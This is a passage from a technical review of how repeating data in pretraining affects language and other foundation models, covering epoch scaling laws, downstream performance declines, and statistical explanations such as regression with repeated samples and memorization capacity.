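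For the second case, they trained models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best epoch count stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 at every size. On code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as models grew. A developer can therefore apply the best epoch count from a small model to a larger one only if the dataset grows in proportion, which is rarely possible for someone who has already collected all the text in a small language.

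The two experiments give different best counts. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the formula Chai and Xiong fitted to the first experiment, 4.5 × (*U*/*N*)^0.51, gives about 7 epochs, while the best count in the second was about 4. The experiments used different model families and learning rates, so even within one paper the best count depends on the training set-up. The direction of the trend is more reliable than any particular number.

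### Three other ways to fit the same effect

Lovelace and colleagues published an added penalty before Chai and Xiong did. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to sixteen epochs. Their simplest law is the Chinchilla law with every repeated token counted as fresh, plus

*P* × (*R* − 1) × *N*/*U*.

This is the same *z* as in Chai and Xiong's cost law. With only the one constant *P* to fit, it explains 95% of the variation in their multi-epoch runs, against 58% for the discounting formula. A version with four constants explains 99%:

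*P* × (*R* − 1)^1.68 × (*N*/*U*^0.64)^1.35

The exponent of 1.68 means the penalty starts small and grows quickly. For the example of 300 million parameters and 1.5 billion tokens, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.007 nats per token at four epochs and 0.11 at sixteen. Assuming about four bytes per token, that is roughly 0.003 and 0.040 bits per byte, well below Chai and Xiong's 0.012 and 0.066. The difference in optimizers may explain part of the gap, since Chai and Xiong mostly used Muon and Lovelace and colleagues used the more common AdamW. When Chai and Xiong compared the two on a small model, the penalty at four epochs was 0.011 with Muon and 0.005 with AdamW.

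Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, discounted repeated data with a formula of the same shape as Muennighoff and colleagues'. They replaced the 15 with a ceiling that falls as models get larger and as unique tokens per parameter increase. They fitted the formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. On runs left out of the fit, its error was about 40% lower than with a fixed ceiling.

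One way to compare the laws is to calculate η for the 252-million-parameter model with 1 billion unique tokens, a case Chai and Xiong measured. The first three rows use each law's published constants.

| Source | η at 4 epochs | η at 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, fixed discount | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Qin and colleagues, variable discount | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, added penalty | 0.94 | 0.30 |
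| Chai and Xiong, measured | 0.72 | 0.14 |

At four epochs, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a fresh one under all of the laws, though the measured value is somewhat lower. At sixteen epochs, the values differ more than fourfold. Part of this difference comes from the formulas, because discounting repeated tokens can only make the gains level off. Part of it must come from the training runs, because the groups used different text, tokenizers and regularization. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, and their loss curves turned upwards, whereas Qin and colleagues searched for the best weight decay, and their curves flattened. This fits Muennighoff and colleagues' expectation that good regularization would produce a plateau.

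The laws also differ on how repetition scales. Qin and colleagues find that a repeated token is worth less when there is more unique text per parameter, but Chai and Xiong find the opposite. Chai and Xiong suspect that the difference comes from Qin and colleagues' method, which calculates η by inverting a fitted law. Where the loss curve is flat, a tiny error in the law becomes a large error in η. When Chai and Xiong tried the same inversion on their own grid, the trend disappeared. Weight decay could also explain the difference, and neither group ran the experiment that would separate the two explanations.

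The studies also disagree about how model size affects tolerance for repeated data. In Qin and colleagues' fit, the effects of *N* and of *U*/*N* on the ceiling almost cancel when the dataset is fixed. Their law therefore predicts nearly the same tolerance for a small model and a large one trained on the same text, whereas Chai and Xiong saw the best epoch count fall fourfold for the larger model. The uncertainty on Qin and colleagues' exponents is wide enough to allow some effect of model size. Lovelace and colleagues' four-constant law differs from Chai and Xiong's results in the other direction. If the model and the dataset both double, its penalty rises by about 40%, while Chai and Xiong's penalty stays the same.

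*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* gives another reason to distrust the exact exponents. On runs that mix a repeated source with other data, Lovelace and colleagues' formula was more accurate when its terms could change in overall size as the model grows, even for repeat counts left out of the fit.

The largest discrepancy concerns Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs. With only 100 million unique tokens, they got the lowest loss from models with roughly 140 to 420 million parameters, trained for about 20 to 60 epochs. Chai and Xiong's formula for the best epoch count gives two to four epochs for such models. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their one-constant law to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, they got a *P* of 0.0029, about an eighth of the 0.023 they found in their own runs. Switching their own training text to a more heavily filtered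 web dataset changed *P* by only 5%, so the choice of web text is probably not the cause. The two groups also used different model designs and tokenizers, and no experiment has isolated which difference matters.

### A larger model or more epochs?

A developer with a fixed dataset and compute to spare can train a larger model, train for more epochs, or do both. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend doing both but favouring more epochs. In one of their tests, with 25 billion unique tokens, the model suggested by their scaling law had 27% fewer parameters than the one suggested by the Chinchilla law and reached a lower loss.

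Unlike Muennighoff and colleagues, Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs beyond a certain amount of compute, based on their own scaling law. They trace the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used for fresh data, which came from the original Chinchilla experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs. When the constants were refitted to these runs, they explained 99%, the discount on extra parameters effectively vanished, and the recommendation reversed.

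They then trained the model that each law recommended for three combinations of data and compute. Each cell gives the model's parameter count, number of epochs and held-out perplexity, where lower is better.

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Law of Muennighoff and colleagues | Law of Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ operations | 280 million, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
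| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ operations | 390 million, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

The larger model with fewer epochs performed better each time. In the bottom row, the model based on the Chinchilla law used twice as much compute as the one above it but had a higher perplexity.

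The evidence is weaker for downstream performance. Lovelace and colleagues' choices also had the lowest average loss across 19 downstream tasks, by 0.04 to 0.05 bits per byte over the next best model. But when they retrained two of these models for another experiment, the downstream averages were 0.02 and 0.06 higher, while perplexity barely changed. The ranking by held-out loss is therefore fairly secure, but the downstream ranking could be noise. Qin and colleagues found across many more runs that downstream results followed held-out loss closely, whether a model had trained for one epoch or several.

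Chai and Xiong's advice falls between the two. With a fixed dataset, they would increase model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, until loss stops improving. For 500 million unique tokens, they put that point at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, with about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Lovelace and colleagues used up to eight times as much compute on the same number of tokens and still lowered the loss, by moving to models with fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong tested no models with fewer than five tokens per parameter, and they expect any further gains to come from larger models below that limit.

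This evidence does not cover much larger models. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that four epochs suit a model with about 3 billion parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models should use fewer. Their law's predictions for runs with repeated data are typically off by about 3.5% of the loss. When they fitted it to their two smallest models and predicted the larger ones, the error was about 8%. Four epochs raised the loss by only about 1% or less in these experiments, so an 8% error could easily hide the difference between three epochs and six.

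## Does downstream performance fall while the pre-training loss still looks good?

Heavy repetition can make a language model worse at downstream tasks while its training loss keeps improving. Experiments with dozens of epochs show this clearly, but experiments with a few epochs show little or no harm. It is less certain that repetition causes the downstream declines researchers have seen partway through long runs while the loss was still falling. Few studies both test models throughout training and compare them with models trained on fresh data.

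### Question answering after 256 epochs

In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained several sizes of T5, a language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. Each run processed about 34 billion tokens (2³⁵) of the web dataset C4. One model saw every token once, while another of the same size saw 134 million tokens (2²⁷) 256 times. They then fine-tuned both on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a short passage. It is scored by exact match, the share of answers that agree word for word with the reference, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

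| Measure | Fresh tokens | 256 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hidden words in held-out text | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.9 | 66.4 |

Over five runs, the standard deviation of each downstream score was between 0.3 and 1.0 points, so drops of two to three points are unlikely to be due to chance. Compute was also equal, which leaves repetition as the cause. But held-out accuracy fell along with the downstream scores, so a developer who tracked it would have noticed the problem before any fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues did not report training loss.

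The damage is small for such an extreme run. The model had 247 million parameters, about two per unique token. At roughly that ratio, Chai and Xiong's next-token models did best after about four epochs and were far worse by the 32nd than a model trained for one epoch. T5 may tolerate repeats better because it hides different words on each pass, so its task changes somewhat when it sees a document again.

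Repetition hurt larger models more. On held-out text, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on the 134 million tokens did worse than a 783-million-parameter model trained on four times as much unique text. Xue and colleagues varied parameters and compute separately to find out which was responsible. Repetition did less harm when they used each layer twice, which halves the parameters for the same compute. It did more harm when they doubled the parameters at similar compute, using a design that sends each token through only some of them. Raising compute two- or fourfold with the parameters fixed made no clear difference. In the later penalty laws, the penalty also depends on parameters per unique token.

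Galactica's developers had suggested that high-quality data protected their model over its four epochs. Xue and colleagues tested this by repeating 134 million tokens of Wikipedia, instead of C4, for 256 epochs. Exact match fell from 82.4 to 79.4 and F1 from 89.9 to 87.6, about as much as with C4. Higher-quality data didn't prevent the drop in this test, though it may still help at four epochs.

The training objective mattered somewhat. Models learn faster with UL2, which mixes gap-filling with next-token prediction, but they also seem to memorize faster. With UL2, held-out accuracy began to fall early in the run, whereas with the plain T5 objective the 247-million-parameter model never got worse during training. Exact match dropped by 2.9 points with UL2 and 2.5 with T5, and F1 dropped by 2.5 and 1.9. In the five-run comparison, the drop was 0.7 to 1.3 points larger with UL2 on all four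 downstream scores. Any one of these differences could be noise, but the drop was larger with UL2 in every case.

### Fifty epochs of brain recordings

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) is the closest published match to the pattern. It studies models for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A separate network first converts each piece of signal into a code. The model then sees a recording with half of the pieces hidden and predicts the codes of the hidden pieces. The researchers pre-trained ten models on three collections of recordings, mostly for 50 epochs. They tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on 23 classification tasks, such as identifying sleep stages, emotions or imagined movements. The scores are balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally however common it is.

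Atom-L has 46 million parameters and was trained on 49,628 hours of EEG. Between epochs 30 and 50, its pre-training loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its mean accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Molecule-B has 5.8 million parameters and was trained on 79,910 hours. Between epochs 10 and 50, its loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949, while its linear-probe accuracy fell from 52.98% to 51.71%.

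These are training losses, plotted in the study's Appendix G from the training records. The researchers report no held-out loss, so the published curves don't show whether the models were also getting worse at predicting unseen recordings.

The table gives mean accuracy over the 23 tasks, in percent, for four of the models.

| Model and test | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 40 epochs | 50 epochs |
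|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom-B, fine-tuned | 54.10 | 55.11 | 54.82 | 54.53 | 54.74 |
| Atom-L, fine-tuned | 57.98 | 57.86 | 59.05 | 56.79 | 57.07 |
| Atom-L, probe | 53.98 | 53.67 | 54.09 | 53.64 | 53.53 |
| Molecule-B, fine-tuned | 55.50 | 55.77 | 56.46 | 56.73 | 55.34 |
| Molecule-B, probe | 52.98 | 52.29 | 52.10 | 51.69 | 51.71 |
| Molecule-L, fine-tuned (30-epoch run) | 58.71 | 58.73 | 56.70 | | |

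The drop in Atom-L is less certain than it looks from the headline numbers. It is measured from the 30th epoch, the highest-scoring of five checkpoints, so any later score would look like a decline. From the 10th epoch, the fall is 0.9 points. After the 30th epoch, scores fell on 14 of the 23 tasks and rose on nine, and two small tasks account for more than 60% of the net drop. One is detecting Parkinson's disease in recordings from 31 people, and the other is spotting the brain's response to errors in recordings from six. On the Parkinson's task, guessing would score 50% and Atom-L's five checkpoints scored 49%, 40%, 55%, 43% and 37%, so changes in that score are very weak evidence about the model. On the task with the most people, separating normal from abnormal recordings in 2,328 patients, accuracy rose slightly, although some of the pre-training data came from the same hospital archive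 and could have helped.

Such swings are common. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tracked a 13-billion-parameter language model through pre-training. The model's scores rose and fell between checkpoints throughout the run in every task category except machine translation, and its answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong.

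Molecule-B's probe is better evidence, because its score drifted down over most of the run and the decline does not depend on one high checkpoint. But the same model's fine-tuned score rose until the 40th epoch, so its features apparently became harder for a linear classifier to use while remaining a good starting point for further training. Molecule-L's fine-tuned score fell two points in the last third of its run, and 16 of 23 tasks got worse, a broader decline than Atom-L's.

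These results don't show that repetition caused the decline. The researchers did not train a comparison model for a single epoch on an equal amount of fresh EEG, so a model that never saw a recording twice might have declined in the same way. A rough check is possible because they also trained models for 50 epochs on every fifth window, which takes about as many steps as ten epochs on all the data. Each cell gives accuracy after fine-tuning, then with a probe.

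| Model | 10 epochs on all the data | 50 epochs on a fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Atom-B | 54.10 / 52.57 | 53.40 / 52.01 |
| Atom-L | 57.98 / 53.98 | 55.26 / 53.09 |
| Molecule-B | 55.50 / 52.98 | 56.35 / 53.09 |

Five times as many repeats changed the two small models' scores by less than a point, raising one and lowering the other. Atom-L did 2.7 points worse with more repeats, which would fit the finding that larger language models tolerate fewer. But that gap is only a little larger than the difference between two of Atom-L's neighbouring checkpoints. The comparison is also uneven, because the runs on all the data, which had fewer repeats, had completed only a fifth of their schedule and the learning rate (the size of each update) was still near its peak. That usually holds a model back, so repetition could have hurt Atom-L by more than 2.7 points.

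The Molecule-B results give a further reason to doubt that repetition is to blame. After 50 epochs, the model trained on a fifth of the data did better (56.35% fine-tuned, 53.09% with a probe) than the one trained on all of it (55.34% and 51.71%). If repeats were the main problem, the larger dataset should have helped, since it was repeated equally often and had five times as many unique windows. The run on all the data also took five times as many steps, so the length of training is a more likely cause.

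The amount of data also suggests that repetition did little harm. Molecule has 35 million windows, most of them built to hold about 256 pieces of signal, so Molecule-B trained on roughly 9 billion unique pieces, or 1,500 for each parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's formula for web text predicts a penalty of about 0.0005 bits per byte for 50 epochs, which is too small to notice. The formula may not hold for EEG, and neighbouring seconds of a recording resemble each other, so there was less independent data than the 9 billion figure implies. But there would have to be far less for repetition to matter as much as it does in small language datasets.

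Long pre-training on EEG doesn't always hurt downstream performance, either. Another EEG model, *STST-JEPA* (2026), predicted a person's age from a recording with an average error of about 6.1 years at the start of pre-training and 3.06 years late in pre-training, as both parts of its training loss declined.

### Downstream scores at equal compute

Muennighoff and colleagues had the fresh-data control that the EEG study lacks, because every run of a given model size used the same compute. The table gives average scores on their 19 language tasks for three model sizes, trained on C4 or on OSCAR, a noisier web dataset. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.

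| Model and dataset | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 7 epochs | 14 epochs | 44 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters, C4 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, OSCAR | 19.4 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
| 4.2 billion parameters, C4 | 22.1 | 22.3 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| 4.2 billion parameters, OSCAR | 21.2 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 14.0 |
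| 8.7 billion parameters, C4 | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 18.3 |
| 8.7 billion parameters, OSCAR | 23.1 | 23.4 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 15.9 |

Most of the averages barely changed up to four epochs. The exception was the smallest model on OSCAR, which lost about a point by the second epoch, roughly twice the standard error. By 14 epochs every model scored 1.5 to 3.8 points lower than its single-epoch counterpart, and by 44 epochs each had lost about a third of its score.

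Models with less unique text, and therefore more epochs, finished with a lower training loss because they had overfitted. Choosing between these runs by training loss would have favored the ones that did worst downstream. These runs are the strongest evidence that repetition itself can produce this pattern, because they used equal compute and the only planned difference was how often the text repeated.

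The results for a few epochs are harder to interpret than the table suggests. The two smaller sizes have five runs per setting, with standard errors mostly below one point, but the largest has only one run per setting. On C4, the largest model scored 26.3 after two epochs, 24.3 after three and 26.8 after four. About three quarters of that dip comes from one test with only 56 questions, where the model's score went from 12.9 to −15.2 and then up to 17.9. A real drop of half a point at three or four epochs could easily go undetected in such data.

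### When held-out loss turns first

These tables cover only the end of each run. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) tracked a next-token model with 1 billion parameters through 64 epochs on 1.5 billion unique tokens. As expected for so little text, the model overfitted and its held-out loss rose, but it kept getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice tests until the end of training.

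This is possible because the tester usually computes the model's loss on each answer and counts the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 2.0 on the right answer and 2.2 on a wrong one, and that overfitting raises these to 2.6 and 3.0. The model now predicts both answers less well, but the gap between them has doubled, so it picks the right one more reliably. The score depends only on the gap, while held-out loss depends on the absolute level. On code tests, where the model has to write the answer itself, scores did eventually fall, though usually after held-out loss began to rise.

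This is compatible with the losses at 44 epochs in Muennighoff and colleagues' tables, because those tables compare runs on repeated data with runs on fresh data, whereas the 64-epoch result compares a model with its own earlier checkpoints. Held-out loss tends to rise before downstream performance peaks, so someone who has no more text may give up some downstream performance by stopping as soon as the loss rises.

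### Training for too long, or for the wrong task

Downstream performance can also fall for reasons other than repetition. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after fine-tuning them to follow instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues argue that longer pre-training makes the model's parameters more sensitive, so later changes to them, including those made by fine-tuning, do more damage. This explanation doesn't involve repeated data, although repeats could have contributed if the last 0.7 trillion tokens included text from earlier in the run.

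Sensitivity would explain the result for Atom-L, whose fine-tuned score fell while its probe score hardly changed. It doesn't explain Molecule-B in the same way, because Molecule-B's probe score fell. Probing doesn't change the network's parameters, so a drop in the probe score has to come from the features themselves.

Probe scores declined in the same way in a study of molecules, and the timing of that decline rules out exact repeats as what started it. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds. The training set had 42.4 billion tokens after they removed duplicate molecules. In one experiment, they trained a model with 4.9 million parameters for four epochs and tested it every quarter of an epoch on 36 tasks, most of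 which involved predicting a molecule's quantum-chemical properties.

Held-out loss fell throughout pre-training. Results after fine-tuning levelled off early, and probe results tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower held-out loss went with a worse probe score. Downstream performance peaked during the first epoch, before any molecule had been repeated, so a second pass over the data could not have started the decline. Near-copies could have contributed, since many molecules differ by only a few atoms.

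Unfamiliar test molecules don't explain it either. Sagawa and Kojima also measured how well the model filled in hidden symbols in the molecules from the downstream tasks, and that loss kept falling too. The problem is probably that filling in symbols and predicting properties are different tasks. Training on filling in symbols seems to help with predicting properties for a while, after which further training makes the features more specialized. The same explanation would also fit Molecule-B.

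Two more of their measurements are relevant to the rival explanations. The curvature of the pre-training loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, fell steadily during training. By this measure, the network was becoming less sensitive while its probe scores declined. They also varied the amount of data, always training for four epochs. Downstream results typically improved when the training set grew from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens, but increasing it to 5.3 billion brought little gain and made some results worse. As with Molecule-B, more unique data at a fixed number of epochs did not help beyond a certain point.

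Language models can also show a mismatch between data and tasks. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in two stages. In the first, downstream scores rose as training loss fell. Among the three configurations tried in the second, those with lower final training loss did worse downstream. The report suggests that the second-stage data differed too much from the tasks. It also notes that a model's average fit to a mixture of sources can improve while its fit to a small part of the mixture, such as code, gets worse. If a repeated source fills much of the mixture, repetition could have the same effect by changing the balance of topics, without any memorization.

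Even a model with a lower held-out loss can do worse on downstream tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pre-trained models with different amounts of weight decay, a method that keeps parameters small, and fine-tuned them on step-by-step reasoning. Models with lower held-out loss usually reasoned better, but in three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse after fine-tuning. So a downstream drop alongside a good held-out loss is not a reliable sign of repetition.

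### The experiment that is missing

To separate these explanations, researchers would need two runs with the same model, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. One run would repeat a limited dataset, and the other would use fresh data throughout. If the limited dataset is also the first part of the fresh data, in the same order, the two runs are identical until the limited dataset starts to repeat. Any later difference comes from the repeats or from chance, and several runs per setting would show how much is due to chance.

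At regular checkpoints, the researchers would record training loss, held-out loss and downstream results, using both fine-tuning and a linear probe. If downstream scores fall in both runs, the cause is the length of training or a mismatch with the tasks. If they fall only in the run with repeated data, the cause is repetition. If scores fall after fine-tuning but stay steady with the linear probe, that would point to the sensitivity that Springer and colleagues describe. The tasks need large test sets because the declines are often only one or two points, and scores on a task with 31 patients can move by 18 points.

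For EEG, a fresh-data run can't match 50 epochs on the full collection, since that would take about 2.5 million hours of new recordings for Atom alone. The repeated dataset has to be smaller instead. One epoch on all 49,628 hours takes as many steps as 50 epochs on about 1,000 hours, and a team could feasibly run each several times. For language models, Muennighoff and colleagues' runs already have equal compute, a fresh-data control and both loss curves, but they lack downstream scores from the middle of training.

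## Why does fitting repeated samples harm everything else?

Repeated data can waste more compute than is spent training on it, so it must interfere with what a model learns from the rest of its data. Some proposed explanations are purely statistical and would apply to any method that learns from examples, while others concern the parts of a neural network that memorize. These explanations can all be true at once, but none fits every measurement.

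### Copies get too much weight

The simplest explanation needs no neural network. Suppose someone estimates an average from 100 independent measurements, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the estimate is then 1/100, or 0.010. Now suppose that only 90 measurements are fresh, and the other ten slots hold copies from a small pool in which each item appears *R* times. The pool has 10/*R* distinct items. Each of them counts *R* times in the sum and so adds *R*² to its variance, which makes 10*R* for the whole pool. The variance of the estimate is

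(90 + 10*R*)/10,000.

The variance of the estimate rises from 0.010 at *R* = 1 to 0.014 at *R* = 5 and 0.019 at *R* = 10, where a single measurement fills all ten slots. An estimate with a variance of 0.019 is about as precise as one from 53 independent measurements.

Lost information explains only a small part of the rise in variance. Deleting the nine spare copies would leave 91 measurements and a variance of 0.011, much lower than with the copies left in. The rest of the rise occurs because one measurement counts ten times, so anything unusual about it shifts the average ten times as much.

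When a share *f* of the data consists of repeats, the same reasoning gives extra variance proportional to *f* × (*R* − 1). This is close to the *f* × *R* rule that Chai and Xiong found for up to 32 repeats.

The explanation fails at higher repeat counts. Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model did worst at about 147 repeats. The formula predicts that this run is equivalent to about 6% of its tokens, but the model did as well as a clean run with two-thirds of the compute. The formula also predicts that harm keeps growing with *R*, but the measured harm shrinks past the peak. An average has only one adjustable number, so fitting the copies has to change it, whereas a model with many parameters can fit the copies with some of them and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

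### The same peak without a transformer

Chudnovsky and colleagues worked this out for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each example has *p* independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1. The target is a fixed weighted sum of all *p* inputs, with no noise. The regression uses only the first *m* inputs, so the contribution of the others acts as noise with variance σ². The training set has *n* examples that appear once and *d* examples that appear *R* times each, for a total of *n* + *Rd* rows.

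In any finite training set, the hidden contribution correlates slightly with the visible inputs by chance. Least squares, the standard fitting method, then attributes some of the hidden contribution to the visible inputs, and the resulting errors in the weights raise the error on new examples. The chance correlations from different training examples partly cancel out, but those from the *R* copies of one example add up because every copy has the same hidden contribution.

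Let *C*ᵤ and *C*_d be the *m* × *m* matrices that sum the products of the visible inputs over the unique examples and over the repeated examples, counting each repeated example once. The expected errors are

test error = σ² × [1 + tr((*C*ᵤ + *RC*_d)⁻¹ (*C*ᵤ + *R*²*C*_d) (*C*ᵤ + *RC*_d)⁻¹)]

training error = σ² × [1 − tr((*C*ᵤ + *R*²*C*_d) (*C*ᵤ + *RC*_d)⁻¹)/(*n* + *Rd*)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The 1 is the error that no choice of weights can remove, because the hidden inputs are missing. The trace in the test error is the extra error from badly estimated weights. A repeated example has *R* times the usual weight in the fit, which gives *RC*_d, and its hidden contribution has *R*² times the usual variance, which gives *R*²*C*_d. If there is just one visible input and it always equals 1, the regression estimates an average. The trace then becomes (*n* + *R*²*d*)/(*n*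 + *Rd*)², which is the (90 + 10*R*)/10,000 of the earlier example when *n* = 90 and *d* = 10/*R*.

With more than one input, the harm no longer grows without limit. The table gives approximate values of both formulas for an invented case with 100 visible inputs and 10,000 training rows, of which 1,000 always belong to the repeated group. Errors are in multiples of σ².

| Copies of each repeated example | Distinct repeated examples | Training error | Test error |
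|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.98 | 1.018 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.97 | 1.027 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 | 1.038 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.020 |

Training error falls all the way down the table, while test error rises and then partly recovers. Each distinct example constrains only one combination of the 100 weights, so once it has enough copies that the fit passes almost exactly through it, more copies barely change the fit. A fully memorized example adds about 0.01 to the test error here. Since the repeated group always fills 1,000 rows, more copies then mean fewer memorized examples and a lower test error. If the harm grew as it does for an average, test error would be about 1.11 at 100 copies and 2.0 at 1,000.

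Chudnovsky and colleagues' formula matched simulated regressions to within numerical precision. When they fixed the number of copies and varied the number of distinct repeated examples, test error again peaked at an intermediate number. That number grew with *m*, much as the size of the most harmful subset grew with model size in their language models.

The resemblance is only qualitative, though. In the invented example above, the peak is near *R* = *n*/*m*, the number of unique examples per weight. The six language models all had 20 training tokens per parameter, so by analogy the same repeat count should have been worst for all of them. Instead, the worst count fell about ninefold from the smallest model to the largest. The regression shows that a peak can appear without attention, layers or even gradual training, but it doesn't explain where the peak falls in language models.

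### Why the first few passes still help

A least-squares fit extracts everything it can from a dataset at once, so fitting every example twice gives the same weights as fitting it once. For a language model, a second epoch helps nearly as much as fresh text, because gradient descent changes the parameters in many small steps and a single pass leaves some of the information unused.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses repetition in linear regression with noisy targets. It defines the effective reuse rate as how many times larger the dataset would have to be for a single pass to match *R* passes over *U* examples, with the best constant learning rate in each case. The test error has three parts. The first is left over from the starting point and shrinks with more steps. The second is random variation from individual examples, which shrinks as the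 learning rate is lowered. The third comes from having only *U* examples, and further passes can't reduce it. Extra steps allow a lower learning rate without leaving more of the starting error, and steps on repeated examples do this almost as well as steps on new ones. The reuse rate is therefore close to *R* while *R* is much smaller than ln *U*.

Once the other two parts are small, the part that depends on *U* dominates and more passes don't help. The reuse rate then levels off at a multiple of ln *U*. If all inputs vary equally, that multiple is a quarter, so a billion examples would support a reuse rate of about 5.

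Yan and colleagues also analysed data in which a few features are common and most are rare, as in natural language. Repeated passes help with features that appear only a few times, because their weights need several passes to become accurate. But the model can't learn a feature that never appears in the dataset, however many passes it makes. The reuse rate again levels off, this time at a power of *U*.

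To test the prediction, they trained a language model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, from 200 million to 2 billion tokens, and compared its held-out loss with that of a run on 200 billion fresh tokens. The reuse rate stayed close to the number of epochs for about five epochs. By their fitted formula, it dropped to three-quarters of the epoch count at about four epochs for the smallest dataset and just under six for the largest.

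The model was the same size throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger dataset from the effect of more tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that tokens per parameter matter more, because on web text the best number of epochs hardly changed when model and dataset grew together. The logarithm in the theory also depends on a constant learning rate. With a decaying rate, which most developers use, Yan and colleagues calculate that the reuse rate can't exceed a constant, however large the dataset is. In their theory, extra passes become useless but never harmful, because the number of inputs stays fixed while the data grows without limit. The theory therefore explains why early repeats are almost as useful as new data, but explaining harm requires a model with enough spare parameters to memorize.

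### Does memorization use up the model's capacity?

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez et al.) proposes that memorizing repeated text takes up parameters the model would otherwise use for general patterns. The main evidence comes from learning curves for models with 800 million parameters. When 90% of the tokens were repeats and each repeated document appeared between about 100 and 10,000 times, held-out loss rose partway through training and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. With 50% repeats, held-out loss had a long plateau instead. Both patterns appeared as loss on the repeated data approached zero.

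Double descent may explain why the harm peaks at intermediate repeat counts. A run with few repeats ends before the bump in test loss, a run with very many gets past it early, and a run in between ends on it. Performance recovers similarly as models get larger. With 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters did about as well as clean models 0.55 times their size, while a model with 1 billion parameters did as well as one 0.8 times its size.

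It may seem odd that training would give up so much on fresh text. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate the incentive with rough numbers. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0, one with 400 million has about 2.2, and perfectly memorized text has a loss of 0. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data and becomes as bad as the smaller model on everything else. Its average training loss is

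0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is lower than 2.0. Training minimizes this average, so it can favour memorizing even when half of the model's effective size is the price.

The same arithmetic limits the damage. If 3% of the tokens are repeats, memorizing them lowers the overall training loss only while the loss on fresh text stays below 2.0/0.97, or about 2.06. With these numbers, a loss of 2.06 corresponds to a model about 1.2 times smaller. The worst reduction measured at 3% was 1.15 times, within that limit. But the calculation shows only that memorizing would lower the training loss, not that memorizing a tenth of the data has to halve the model's effective size.

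Hernandez and colleagues present that last step as a conjecture. They did not measure how many parameters stored the repeated text, and list that as future work.

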